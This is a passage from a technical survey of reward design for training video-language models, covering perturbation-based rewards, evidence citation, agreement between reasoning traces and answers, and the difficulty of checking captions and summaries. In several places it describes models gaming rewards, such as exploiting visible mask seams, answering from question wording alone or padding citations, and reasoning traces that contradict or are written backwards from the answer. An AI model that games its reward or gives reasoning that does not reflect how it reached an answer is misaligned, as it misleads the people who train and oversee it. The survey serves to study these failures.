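Hiding the evidence is a more direct test. If a model still answers correctly when the key moment or object is missing, it must be using something else. Kang and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept about 88 percent of its accuracy when they masked the object the question asks about. Some of that accuracy may come from the surroundings or from the mask itself, because a mask that follows an object's outline still shows its shape.

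### Turning the tests into rewards

Kang and colleagues' method, Behavior Pack Optimization (BPO), trains a model on how such changes should affect its answers. Ordinary GRPO samples several answers to one clip. BPO samples one answer to the original clip and one to each of three altered versions, and these four answers are called a behavior pack. A keyword rule selects the alterations based on the question. Questions with words such as "before", "order" or "direction" count as temporal, and all others count as questions about events, objects or counts.

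| Alteration | Question type | Answer that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Background hidden, key object visible | Events, objects, counts | The same as for the original clip |
| Key object hidden | Both | A different one, with more credit for stating that the evidence is insufficient |
| One or two key seconds cut out | Events, objects, counts | A different one, with more credit for stating that the evidence is insufficient |
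| Frames reversed | Temporal | The opposite one |
| Frames shuffled | Temporal | A different one, or a statement that the evidence is insufficient |

Kang and colleagues call these rewards stability, sensitivity and honest abstention. Suppose a model is asked what a cook puts in the pan and answers "garlic" for the original clip. It should repeat "garlic" when only the background is hidden. When the garlic is hidden, the model gets none of this reward for answering "garlic" and the most for saying that the evidence is insufficient.

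The total reward also covers the correctness of the answer, the frames cited as evidence, the consistency of the written trace and the format. The advantage of an answer to altered clip $v$ is its reward minus that of the answer to the original clip $v_0$:

$$A_v = R_v - R_{v_0}$$

The original answer's advantage is therefore zero, so apart from the drift penalty, only the answers to altered clips change the model. Using the original answer's reward as the baseline corrects for differences in difficulty between questions, but it also makes the update depend heavily on that one answer. If the original answer is wrong and earns 0.2, a mediocre answer to an altered clip still gets a positive advantage if it earns 0.4.

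With the same starting checkpoint and nearly the same compute, BPO reached 67.4 percent macro accuracy on TempCompass, MVBench and NExT-QA, compared with 62.7 percent for plain GRPO. Its accuracy on the hard temporal questions was 7.8 points higher, at 61.2 percent, and its abstention F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.47. These are averages over five runs with small standard deviations, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

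Key-sensitivity, the masking measure, rose from 31.5 to 54.6 percent. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the video, because BPO rewards the same reaction that the test measures. The gains on unaltered clips are more convincing, and they extend to Video-MME (3.8 points) and LongVideoBench (3.6 points).

Removing one reward at a time mostly affected the behaviour that reward targets. Without the sensitivity reward, key-sensitivity fell to 38.4 percent. Without the abstention reward, F1 fell to 0.43, below that of plain GRPO. A likely reason is that the model still earned credit for changing its answer when evidence was missing, so it learned to give another confident answer instead of declining to answer.

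BPO penalizes a model that relies on wording alone, because it gives the same answer with and without the evidence. But BPO can also reward a model for detecting the edit. Kang and colleagues describe a case where masking left a visible seam that the model used as a cue, so its key-sensitivity was high for the wrong reason. Shuffled frames also produce visible jumps that a model could learn to recognize. BPO doesn't cover questions such as what would have happened without a certain object, and the model tends to answer these by repeating its original answer.

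### Questions about the alteration itself

*ViSS-R1* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2025) asks the model to identify how a video has been altered. It rotates the frames by one of four angles, plays the video forwards or in reverse, or splits it into four parts and swaps two of them. These give questions with four, two and six options respectively. Because a program picks the alteration at random, the stored answer needs no human labelling and the question's wording can't reveal it.

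Pretext-GRPO+ trains on these questions alone for 500 steps, then on ordinary questions for 1,000. ViSS-R1 first uses SFT to teach the model to answer in two parts, then trains it to answer both kinds of question at once about the same altered clip. The model earns 0.5 for naming the alteration, in addition to the rewards for the ordinary answer and the format.

In the ablations, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 59.4 percent with the extra reward and 57.7 percent without it, both from single runs. Rewarding only the alteration question and the format, with no credit for ordinary answers, still raised the average from 54.6 percent after SFT to 56.3 percent. The largest gain was on TempCompass, from 70.6 to 74.3 percent. Either closer attention to the frames or practice in producing readable answers could explain this.

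A model can still answer the ordinary question from text alone, although it needs the video for the self-made one. It could recognize the rotation from one frame, earn the 0.5 reward, and then answer the ordinary question by choosing the longest option. Detecting a swap may also require only noticing an abrupt cut. The reward for naming the alteration levelled off after about 100 steps, so these questions seem to stop being challenging early in training.

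Fang and colleagues also tested models on altered videos. On Video-MME, Video-R1 lost 3.4 points and ViSS-R1 lost 1.2, which they interpret as robustness. Yet Kang and colleagues treat an unchanged answer to a reversed clip as a failure when the question is about order. A small loss could mean that the model recovers the original order or that it never used the order. Separate scores for questions that depend on direction would help distinguish these two explanations.

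### Rewards for pointing to the evidence

Another approach asks the model to name the part of the video it relied on. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I Seek You in Videos*, apply this to film and television clips, with questions about a person shown in a reference photo. The model lists the shots it used, and the training program then shows it only those shots and asks again. If both answers are right, the reward is

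$$0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of shots in which the person appears and $k$ is the number listed, up to $N$. For a person who appears in five shots, listing two earns 0.875. Nobody has to label the useful shots in advance.

Adding this reward raised accuracy from 55.4 to 57.0 percent, or about 22 more correct answers on the 1,377 test questions. The reward discourages the model from listing irrelevant shots when the question depends on the video. But the second attempt includes the same question and options, so if the model can answer from the text alone, it earns the full reward by listing any single shot. Gao and colleagues could catch this by also asking the question with the listed shots removed.

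Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason*, use a weaker check. Their model cites frame numbers, and if its answer is right and correctly formatted, it earns

$$\frac{K - E}{1 + K}$$

or zero if that is negative, where $K$ is the number of valid frame numbers and $E$ the number of invalid ones. A number is valid if the frame exists, whatever the frame shows. Citing three frames earns 0.75, and citing all 16 earns 0.94, so the formula favours long lists over careful selection. It prevents the model from inventing frame numbers but not from citing irrelevant frames.

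Without this reward, accuracy fell from 43.3 to 41.0 percent on VSI-Bench and from 54.2 to 52.1 percent on VideoMMMU. The system tested samples several answers and takes a vote, weighting each answer by the frames it cites. The reward may therefore help mainly by making the citations consistent enough for the vote.

### Preference-trained models under the same tests

Kang and colleagues ran the masking and abstention tests on one preference-trained model, their re-implementation of TPO. It behaved much like their version of Video-R1, and its key-sensitivity was 33.8 percent, far below BPO's 54.6 percent. Its training pairs came largely from stored answers, so the result is little evidence about training on pairs labelled by a judge model.

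The other tests don't cover models trained on video preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues' retest of trained models included only SFT and reinforcement learning, as did Fang and colleagues' test on altered videos.

It therefore remains untested whether training on preference pairs made by altering the video, such as TPO's, reinforces reliance on wording cues less than rewarding the correct answer letter does. This could be tested by measuring accuracy without the video, on the same questions, before and after each kind of training.

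## Checks on whether the written reasoning supports the answer

A reward for the right answer doesn't depend on the reasoning before it, so GRPO can reinforce reasoning that contradicts the answer. Several groups have therefore measured how often a model's reasoning and answer agree.

### How often reasoning and answer agree

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, measured agreement on SEED-Bench-R1, their test built on first-person videos. The model receives a goal, the video so far and an image of the current moment, and picks the next action. The right option is what the person in the video did next, and the wrong options come from the same video. All training questions use kitchen videos. The test questions have three levels:

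- Level 1 uses the same source of kitchen videos as the training set.
- Level 2 has similar tasks, but in new kitchens with new people.
- Level 3 adds hobbies, recreation and work, in many indoor and outdoor settings.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 of the 50,000 training questions. Accuracy on Level 3 was 31.3 percent before training, 42.7 percent after SFT and 46.7 percent after GRPO. However, GPT-4.1, used as a judge, found that the GRPO model's reasoning sufficiently supported its answer in only 57.9 percent of cases. In a golf video, for example, the reasoning points to moving the ball to the tee, but the final answer is to hit the ball with the club. Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO improved perception more than reasoning, since attention maps show that the model attended closely to the ball on the tee.

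A single agreement rate doesn't show whether training lowered it. *Video-R2* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement before training and after each stage, using a narrower test. The test counts only correct answers, and a language model extracts the last conclusion stated in the reasoning, which must match the final answer. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, agreement was 55.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B prompted to reason before this training, 96.8 percent after SFT on reasoning traces, and 76.8 percent after GRPO. Accuracy rose from 47.3 to 48.9 and then 52.3 percent. GRPO therefore reversed about half of SFT's gain in agreement, but agreement remained higher than before training.

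Other measurements also show a fall in agreement between reasoning and answer, though its size varies. *VIDEOP2R* (2025) reports mismatches in under 5 percent of cases after SFT and at least 16 percent in two models trained with reinforcement learning, one of them Video-R1. In *Faithful GRPO* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, mismatches rose from 7.4 to 26.1 percent over 1,000 steps of GRPO while accuracy rose from 57.7 to 65.1 percent. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller change on MMVU, where agreement fell from 82.3 to 79.7 percent. Human raters also found a drop, from 86 to 82 percent, but that is a difference of two responses out of 50.

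### Which one is right when they disagree

Figures in *Video-R2* suggest that many of Video-R1's correct answers come from something other than its written reasoning, though some of the mismatches between reasoning and answer may be traces without a clear conclusion. On MVBench, Video-R1 answered 65.1 percent of questions correctly. Its reasoning and answer agreed in 77.2 percent of the correct responses and 75.7 percent of all responses, so about 61 percent of the answers that did not match the reasoning were right, nearly the same as its overall accuracy. On SciVideoBench, a harder test of scientific videos, the same calculation gives 55 percent, about twice the model's overall accuracy of 26.8 percent. If the mismatches were only errors in copying a sound conclusion, nearly all of the mismatched answers would be wrong.

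Huang and colleagues report nearly the opposite for Video-R1 on MMVU. They found correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 18.4 percent of responses, and wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer in 2.5 percent. Maaz and colleagues, also on MMVU, found correct answers that departed from the reasoning in 9.6 percent of responses, and wrong answers that did so in 8.6 percent. The totals are similar, at 21 and 18 percent, so both papers support the claim that Video-R1's answers often contradict its reasoning. It is unsettled whether the reasoning or the answer is usually right when they conflict, and this may depend on the judge model and the number of frames.

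Either kind of mismatch is a problem for training, because GRPO also penalizes sound reasoning when a wrong answer follows it.

### A bonus for reasoning that leads to the answer

GRPO-CARE, the method Chen and colleagues propose, adds a reward for agreement without anyone having to grade the reasoning.

1. The model writes a group of responses, each with reasoning $z_i$ and an answer $a_i$, and earns the usual rewards for correctness and format.
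2. The method keeps the responses whose correctness reward is at least the group's average. With rewards of 0 and 1, these are the correct ones.
3. A slowly updated copy of the model receives the video and question $x$ together with the reasoning, and the method computes the average probability that the copy assigns to the answer's tokens:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|a_i|} \sum_{t} \pi_{\text{copy}}(a_{i,t} \mid x, z_i, a_{i,<t})$$

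4. Values above 0.95 count as 0.95. A response earns a bonus of 0.5 if its value is no more than 0.01 below the average of the kept responses.
5. GRPO computes the advantages from the total rewards, without the usual drift penalty.

Every ten steps, the copy's weights move 0.5 percent of the way towards the current model's weights. After 1,000 steps, the starting weights still make up about 61 percent of the copy, so the copy used to judge the reasoning stays close to the original model.

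Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the copy gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. After the cap, the average is 0.71, so the first two earn the bonus. Their advantage is +1.35, compared with +0.58 for the other two correct answers and -0.96 for the wrong ones. Without the bonus, every correct answer would have an advantage of +1. Unlike Video-R1's frame-order bonus, this one distinguishes between correct answers, so normalization doesn't cancel it. It can also give a signal when all eight answers are correct.

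The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Reasoning supports answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 40.1 | 31.3 | – |
| SFT | 46.2 | 46.3 | 42.7 | – |
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without drift penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus when the copy reaches the right answer from the reasoning | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
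| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

On Level 3, GRPO-CARE beat GRPO by 6.7 points in accuracy and 24.5 points in agreement. Dropping the drift penalty alone gave 4.6 points of accuracy and 12.1 of agreement, and the bonus added the remaining 2.1 and 12.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty mostly constrains the reasoning, because it is much longer than the answer, and so keeps the reasoning from adapting as the answers change.

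In the fifth row, the highest agreement doesn't come with the highest accuracy. Maaz and colleagues found a sharper trade-off. Their main method rewards timestamped claims that match a reference trace, but only if the reasoning and answer agree. It reached 81.6 percent agreement and 53.0 percent accuracy. When they rewarded agreement directly, agreement rose to 98.4 percent but accuracy fell to 49.3 percent. This may be because a wrong answer can also earn the reward if the reasoning matches it. *Faithful GRPO* suggests the trade-off isn't inevitable. It treats consistency as a constraint on training and reports a 1.7 percent mismatch rate, with 67.2 percent accuracy against 65.1 percent for plain GRPO.

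### What an agreement check can miss

In GRPO-CARE, the copy receives the video and the question as well as the reasoning. If either makes the answer obvious, the copy will give it a high probability regardless of the reasoning. Comparing responses to the same question removes part of this effect. But a trace can also score well just by ending with the answer, without supporting it.

Reasoning can also agree with the answer and still be false, as in the traces with made-up details that Luo and colleagues describe. If a model invents a red ball in a man's hand and answers "a red ball", the answer passes an agreement check. *Video-ToC* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that on VideoHallucer, a test for such inventions, Video-R1 scored 45.4 percent and the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.5 percent.

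Maaz and colleagues add a second score for how much the reasoning relies on the video. Their judge model receives only text and rates how specific the visual claims are, so a trace with invented timestamps and colours could score well. They state that the score measures claimed rather than verified reliance on the video.

### Whether reasoning improves the answer

If the answer often comes from elsewhere, the reasoning may be unnecessary. VideoAuto-R1, the system that answers, reasons and answers again, allows a direct test, because both answers come from the same model. Liu and colleagues train it with the reward

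$$R = 0.9\, r_1 + 1.1\, r_2 + r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\, f$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the first and second answers. The higher weight on the second discourages the model from replacing a correct first answer with a wrong one. If the model can't answer at once, it may write a fixed sentence announcing step-by-step analysis instead, and $f$ is 1 if its second answer is then correct.

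Deferring increases the reward mainly on hard questions with many choices. With four choices, a random guess gets an average reward of 0.225, so deferring is better only if the second answer is right more than 75 percent of the time. With ten choices, the average for a guess falls to 0.09, and deferring is better if the second answer is right more than 30 percent of the time.

The threshold for stopping after the first answer is a geometric mean probability of 0.97 per token, and the system always continues if the model has deferred. The table compares always using the first answer, always using the second, and choosing between them by confidence. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column is a test in which the model must answer the same question correctly for two similar videos.

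| Answer used | Average tokens | Video-MME | MVBench | MMVU | VideoMMMU | Paired videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 67.3 | 70.9 | 69.3 | 54.6 | 39.0 |
| Second | 91 | 67.3 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 39.8 |
| By confidence | 44 | 67.3 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 39.4 |

Reasoning added 4.1 points on VideoMMMU and less than a point elsewhere. Using confidence to decide when to reason kept almost all of that gain with about half the tokens. For temporal grounding, Liu and colleagues always stop after the first answer because reasoning didn't improve the time spans. This fits the *TimeLens* result that grounding works about as well or better without a reasoning trace.

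On the same training data, ordinary GRPO with reasoning scored 66.1 percent on Video-MME and 56.4 percent on VideoMMMU. Rewarding both answers without the bonus for deferring gave almost the same scores, 66.0 and 56.4 percent. Adding the bonus raised the scores to 67.3 and 58.6 percent, so the system's lead over ordinary GRPO on these two tests seems to depend on not forcing the model to guess.

Other work also finds that long traces are often unnecessary. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO alone to reason briefly, and it outperformed a model trained extensively on long traces. In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjust the balance between accuracy and length rewards within each group of answers. Their method used 13 to 39 percent fewer tokens than carefully tuned fixed weights, at similar accuracy.

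Tan and colleagues keep the reasoning on every question but train harder on questions that seem to need it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first answers each question eight times without reasoning. If $\alpha$ of these answers are correct, the question's "reasoning demand" is

$$\gamma = e^{-\alpha/8}$$

and a correct answer after reasoning earns $\gamma$ instead of 1. Because GRPO's normalization would cancel $\gamma$, Tan and colleagues multiply the advantage by it afterwards. They also drop questions that the model nearly always or hardly ever answers correctly, which leaves values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 6 and of $\gamma$ from 0.78 down to 0.47. The hardest remaining questions therefore count about 1.6 times as much as the easiest.

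Weighting questions by how often direct answers fail raised accuracy by 0.5 points on MMVU, 0.8 on MVBench and 1.0 on Video-MME compared with equal weights. The gains are small and may partly reflect a general preference for difficult questions, since the formula doesn't measure how much reasoning helps. A question about a blurred object gets a high weight even if reasoning can't settle it, and a lucky guess on that question is reinforced more strongly than a well-argued answer to an easier one. The formula does usefully give less weight to questions the model can answer from the text alone.

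### Reading a trace as evidence

Reasoning written before an answer didn't necessarily produce it. VideoAuto-R1 answers once, writes a reasoning trace, then answers again, so the trace can't explain how the model reached its first answer. When the second answer corrects the first, as on some VideoMMMU questions, the trace is better evidence that reasoning affected the second answer, because something between the two changed the result.

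The training data can also teach a model to write reasoning backwards from a known answer. For Video-ToC, the language model that wrote the SFT traces was given the correct answer and told to write as if it didn't know it. Maaz and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct answer when it wrote their traces. A model that imitates such traces learns to write convincing reasoning for an answer, whether or not it found the answer that way.

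A trace that draws on the video may not help the model answer correctly. In *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026) replaced the video with a different one and asked untrained Qwen2.5-VL models the same questions. The reasoning changed almost completely, and the final answer changed in 60 percent of cases for the 7B model and 67 percent for the 32B model. Yet on the original videos, reasoning lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 59.1 percent to 53.3 or 51.8 percent, depending on how strictly the scoring program read the answers.

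Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, test whether a model's answers depend on the evidence it cites. They trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to cite a time span and a region of the picture for each step of reasoning. On CLEVRER, blacking out the cited regions made 9.7 percent of correct answers wrong, compared with 4.5 percent for regions of the same size elsewhere. On NExT-QA, which uses real videos, the figures were 2.3 and 2.1 percent. An object detector confirmed about 60 percent of the NExT-QA citations, against under 20 percent for random regions, so the citations weren't arbitrary.

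The model may have found the same object in other frames. The cited objects were visible in 14 of the 16 frames on average, but the training traces cited only about two of those frames. When the researchers hid the named objects in every frame, 10.2 percent of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5 percent for the control. This still doesn't establish that the answer came from the reasoning, because on CLEVRER, models trained to answer without reasoning depended on the key evidence about as much as models that reasoned.

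Testing the reasoning itself requires holding the video fixed and changing how the reasoning relates to the answer. Huang and colleagues come close to this by keeping a model's trace, shuffling the answer options and asking for the answer again. On Video-MME, the model chose its original answer again in only 12.5 percent of cases after SFT and 25.6 percent after GRPO, while random choice among four options would give 25 percent. They attribute the low rates to traces that end with a letter, such as "the answer is (C)", which the model repeats even when C stands for a different option. In those cases the trace influences the answer mainly through its final letter rather than the argument before it.

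## Why captions, summaries and faithful description resist a fixed check

Almost every reward described so far scores a letter, a number or a time span. People also want video models to describe and summarize what happens, but no simple program can distinguish a good description or summary from a bad one.

### Three conditions for a checkable reward

A fixed rule works well as a reward when three conditions hold:

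1. The acceptable answers are few enough to list, or a label defines them exactly, as it does for a time span.
2. The rule can compare an answer with the stored one without understanding the video.
3. Bad answers don't score well.

The second condition matters because a checker that has to watch the clip is itself a video model and can make the same mistakes as the model being trained. The third condition rarely holds completely, even for multiple-choice questions.

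| Task | Acceptable answers fit a list | Check works without understanding the video | Bad answers score badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Yes, one letter | Yes | Mostly, but guesses and wording cues can earn the reward |
| Counting | Yes, one number | Yes | Mostly, but small numbers are easy to guess |
| Temporal grounding | Yes, if the event has clear boundaries | Yes | Mostly, but wide spans can earn partial credit |
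| Dense captioning | Time spans yes, sentences no | Time spans yes, sentences no | Only for the time spans |
| Narrative summary | No | No | No, an accurate summary can leave out what matters |
| Hallucination-free description | No | No | No, an empty description contains no errors |

Dense captioning, which describes the events of a video in detail, is partly checkable. A program can match each predicted time span to a labelled one and compute their temporal IoU. But the labels depend on what the annotator counts as one event. Cracking eggs, whisking them and frying them could be three events or one. The sentences are harder to check than the time spans, because one event has many correct descriptions. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason why captioning lacks an objective reward, and adds that judge models can favour brief captions as well as wordy ones.

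### What word-overlap scores measure

The oldest automatic check on a caption counts the words it shares with a reference caption written by a person. BLEU counts shared words and short word sequences, as do the ROUGE scores in Video-R1's reward for free-form answers. *ExCap3D* (2025) explains that CIDEr also counts shared sequences but gives less weight to those that are common across all the reference captions. For example, "in the" counts for little and "whisks the eggs" counts for more.

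None of these scores measures truth. Take the reference "A woman pours milk into the bowl before adding the eggs" and two candidates:

- "A woman pours milk into the bowl after adding the eggs" is false. It shares 10 of 11 words with the reference, 8 of 10 word pairs, and a longest common sequence of 10 words.
- "She puts the eggs in a dish that already holds milk" is true. It shares 4 of 11 words, 1 of 10 word pairs, and a longest common sequence of 2 words.

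The average of the three ROUGE scores is 0.87 for the false sentence and 0.22 for the true one. CIDEr's weights don't solve the problem, because replacing "before" with "after" breaks a few word sequences, and the penalty depends on how rare those sequences are, not on how much the meaning changes.

Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, tested such scores on long captions from six current models. Annotators watched 196 short clips and either accepted each description of the whole clip or corrected it. They accepted 752 descriptions and rejected 392. The researchers scored each description against the approved descriptions of the same clip from the other models. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted description scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

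BLEU reached 0.510, a score similar to CIDEr reached 0.528, and preferring the shorter description reached 0.524. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the video and listed the defects it found, did only slightly better at 0.558. BLEU also misranked the models, placing Qwen3.8-27B third of six even though the annotators accepted its descriptions least often.

These results may be somewhat too pessimistic. One annotator judged each caption and a reviewer then checked that judgment, so nobody measured how often two people would independently agree. Inconsistent verdicts would pull every score towards 0.5. The captions were also mostly good, and a single material error was enough to reject one, so there was little difference between accepted and rejected captions for a crude score to detect.

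Overlap scores do better on short captions that vary more in quality. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) compares many scores with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On one standard set of image captions, tau was 0.31 for BLEU, 0.32 for ROUGE and 0.44 for CIDEr. Another test used pairs of image captions in which one caption contained a wrong word. ROUGE scored the correct caption higher 72 percent of the time with one reference caption and 79 percent with four. Results depend heavily on the dataset, though, and *GroundCap* (2025) reports correlations only between -0.2 and 0.2 on its own image captions.

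More references also help on video. EMScore, which compares captions by their learned representations instead of their exact words, had a tau of 0.29 with one reference caption and 0.37 with nine. But no practical number of references covers everything a person could truthfully write about a clip. People also disagree about which captions are good. When Koyama and colleagues collected ratings of video captions on a five-point scale, agreement between raters was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

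### A caption with eight claims

A more careful check breaks a caption into separate claims and compares their meaning with a list of facts. This handles paraphrases, but the list can still be incomplete.

Suppose the reference for a cooking clip lists six facts: the cook chops an onion, heats oil, fries the onion, adds garlic, pours in stock and tastes the soup. A model's caption makes eight claims. Five match the first five facts. Two more, that the cook wears a red apron and that there is a window behind the stove, are true but not on the list. The last, that the cook adds cream, is false.

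Precision is the share of the caption's claims that are right, and recall is the share of the listed facts that the caption includes. Recall here is 5/6. Precision is 5/8 if only listed facts count as right, but 7/8 if the apron and the window count too. A program that has only the list can compute the 5/8, but someone or something has to check the video to get the 7/8.

The table shows what happens to these measures when the caption changes.

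| Caption | Precision against the list | True precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight claims | 5/8 = 0.63 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Without the apron and the window | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Only "the cook chops an onion" | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| All eight claims plus 20 guesses, of which only "tastes the soup" is true | 6/28 = 0.21 | 8/28 = 0.29 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

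Rewarding precision alone favours saying little. Suppose a caption makes eight claims and seven are true. Even with true precision, which gives credit for unlisted details, adding a claim that has probability $q$ of being true changes the expected score from 7/8 to $(7+q)/9$. This raises the score only if $q$ is above 7/8, so the model scores better on average by leaving out a detail that is 80 percent likely to be true. Rewarding recall alone encourages guessing, because an extra claim can't lower recall and might match a listed fact.

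A common compromise is the F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the number of claims plus the number of listed facts. For the original caption this is 10/14, or 0.71. Deleting the apron and the window raises it to 10/12, or 0.83, while deleting the false claim about cream raises it only to 10/13, or 0.77. F1 discourages both very short and very long captions, but a true detail that isn't on the list lowers the score as much as a false one.

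The same tension between precision and recall appears in training. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained the same SFT model with GRPO under different rewards and tested the results on DREAM-1K, a benchmark that compares the events in a caption with those in a reference. The SFT model had a precision of 31.4 percent and a recall of 38.8 percent. A reward for precision alone raised precision to 43.1 percent but lowered recall to 34.6 percent. A reward for recall alone raised recall to 39.9 percent and precision to 36.4 percent. Precision rose even with the recall reward, perhaps partly because that reward gave credit only for claims that a judge model had first checked against the video.

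### Summaries and the choice of what matters

A summary has to be accurate, but its writer also has to choose what to include. If one summary of a football match covers the goals and another covers a player's injury, both can be accurate, and which one is better depends on what the reader wants to know.

Researchers have mostly studied disagreement over video summaries using selected footage, not text. Otani, Nakashima and colleagues examined TVSum in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Video Summaries* (2019). TVSum is a set of 50 YouTube videos in which people rated the importance of each two-second segment. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.18 on Kendall's tau. For one video, two annotators gave high ratings to nearly the opposite parts from everyone else.

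The standard score for these summaries, an F1 score based on how many frames a summary shares with the human ones, did not reliably separate human summaries from random ones. Human summaries averaged 0.54 against each other, while summaries built from random importance ratings averaged 0.57. The random summaries scored well because the usual software fills a summary with short segments to stay within the length limit, so it often picks the same segments whatever the ratings. On a second dataset, SumMe, human summaries did score higher than random ones, 0.31 to 0.19.

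Otani and colleagues also asked 30 people to compare a human summary with a random one for each video. On a scale from -2 to 2, the average preference for the human summaries was just 0.17. For most videos, each summary had some viewers who strongly preferred it. In their comments, some valued coverage of the events and others wanted many scenes with the main people or objects.

In *How Good is a Video Summary?* (2021), eleven people chose similar segments when a video had obvious high points, such as goals in football, and less similar ones when it had none. *Viewpoint-aware Video Summarization* (2018) gave annotators a particular theme to look for, and their ratings agreed more within a theme than across themes. A training set could therefore reduce disagreement by stating the purpose of each summary. This would make the task easier to check, but the task would no longer match the open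 requests that users often make.

Written summaries vary as well. In *TR-EduVSum* (Eğin and Onan, 2026), 138 students wrote 3,281 summaries of 82 Turkish computer science lectures, with at least 36 summaries per lecture. Eğin and Onan used a language model's numerical representations of the text to measure how similar in meaning each lecture's summaries were. Similarity averaged about 0.65 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 between lectures. This measure can't fully separate differences in content from those in wording, but they conclude that one human summary can't reliably represent a video.

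They instead group sentences with similar meanings and keep the five points that the most students included. A list like this could serve as a stored answer, and it would reflect more than one person's taste. But making it takes dozens of summaries per video, and checking against it would penalize a summary written for a reader with different interests from the majority.

People agree more once someone has decided what a summary should cover. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three people independently scored coverage on 240 items, and their scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.78. A language model's scores correlated with their average at 0.71. The materials differ too much for a direct comparison with TVSum, but the result suggests choosing the content is harder to standardize than checking whether a summary includes it.

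### Hallucination and the whole video

*Models See Hallucinations* (2023) defines a hallucination in a video caption as text that contradicts the video or describes something that doesn't appear in it. The second kind is especially hard to check. If a caption mentions a dog, one frame with a dog is enough to confirm it, but a checker has to go through the entire video to establish that there is no dog. If it receives only sampled frames, it could miss a dog that appeared between two of them.

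Some errors don't show up in any single frame. *ELV-Halluc* is a benchmark for cases where a model recognizes the details correctly but combines them into the wrong event. *MoHallBench* (2026) tests whether models report expected movements that never happen. For example, a model might report that someone drank because a hand lifted a glass. Errors like this, where the model infers the next step from the start of an action, were the most severe among the ten models tested.

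Camera movement also causes errors. In a clip from Khedia and colleagues, small dark balls roll away from the viewer while the camera moves forward. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the camera as panning right and the balls as rolling towards the viewer. A text-only check could find this error only if the reference happened to describe the same movement.

Current benchmarks deal with the problem in three ways, each of which gives up something.

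The simplest approach is to ask yes-or-no questions. VideoHallucer, on which Video-R1 scored below its base model, pairs a question about something in the video with one about something false. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly (*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, 2026), so random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. This satisfies all three conditions reasonably well, but it tests only the errors that the question writers thought of. Some pairs can also be answered correctly without the video. In *ARGUS*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o did so for 32.5 percent of the pairs in a subset.

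A model that answers such questions correctly can still make things up when it writes freely. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, a model confirmed that a clip contained one chameleon, then described two in its caption.

Their own benchmark takes the second approach and compares captions with human references. GPT-4o decides whether the reference supports each sentence of a model's caption, and unsupported sentences count as hallucinations. The benchmark also penalizes telling actions in the wrong order. The same procedure in reverse measures omissions, so an empty caption can't win. Under the rule for unsupported sentences, the red apron and the window in the cooking example would both count as hallucinations. The references therefore have to be extremely detailed, and they average 477 words for clips that average 26 seconds. *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical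 Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead penalizes only contradictions, to avoid punishing paraphrases, but an invented detail may then go unpenalized if the reference doesn't mention it.

The third approach is for people to check every sentence against the video. In *VidOmni-Bench*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had five models describe 500 videos, which ran from 4 seconds to 90 minutes. Five annotators labelled each of about 64,000 sentences correct, incorrect or unknown, and the majority decided. On average, 24 to 45 percent of the sentences in a caption were wrong, depending on the model, and 86 to 94 percent of captions contained at least one error. Verifying the sentences required about 54 percent of the video, compared with 3.4 percent for a typical question in Video-MME.

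Even careful people miss errors when they check a description as a whole. The annotators in Khedia and colleagues' study also judged each caption in parts, a few seconds of video at a time. They found camera errors in 12.8 percent of captions this way, against 2.7 percent when they judged the overall description. Part of the difference arises because only the detailed version of the caption had to describe the camera. But the annotators also found every other type of error 1.5 to 2.8 times as often.

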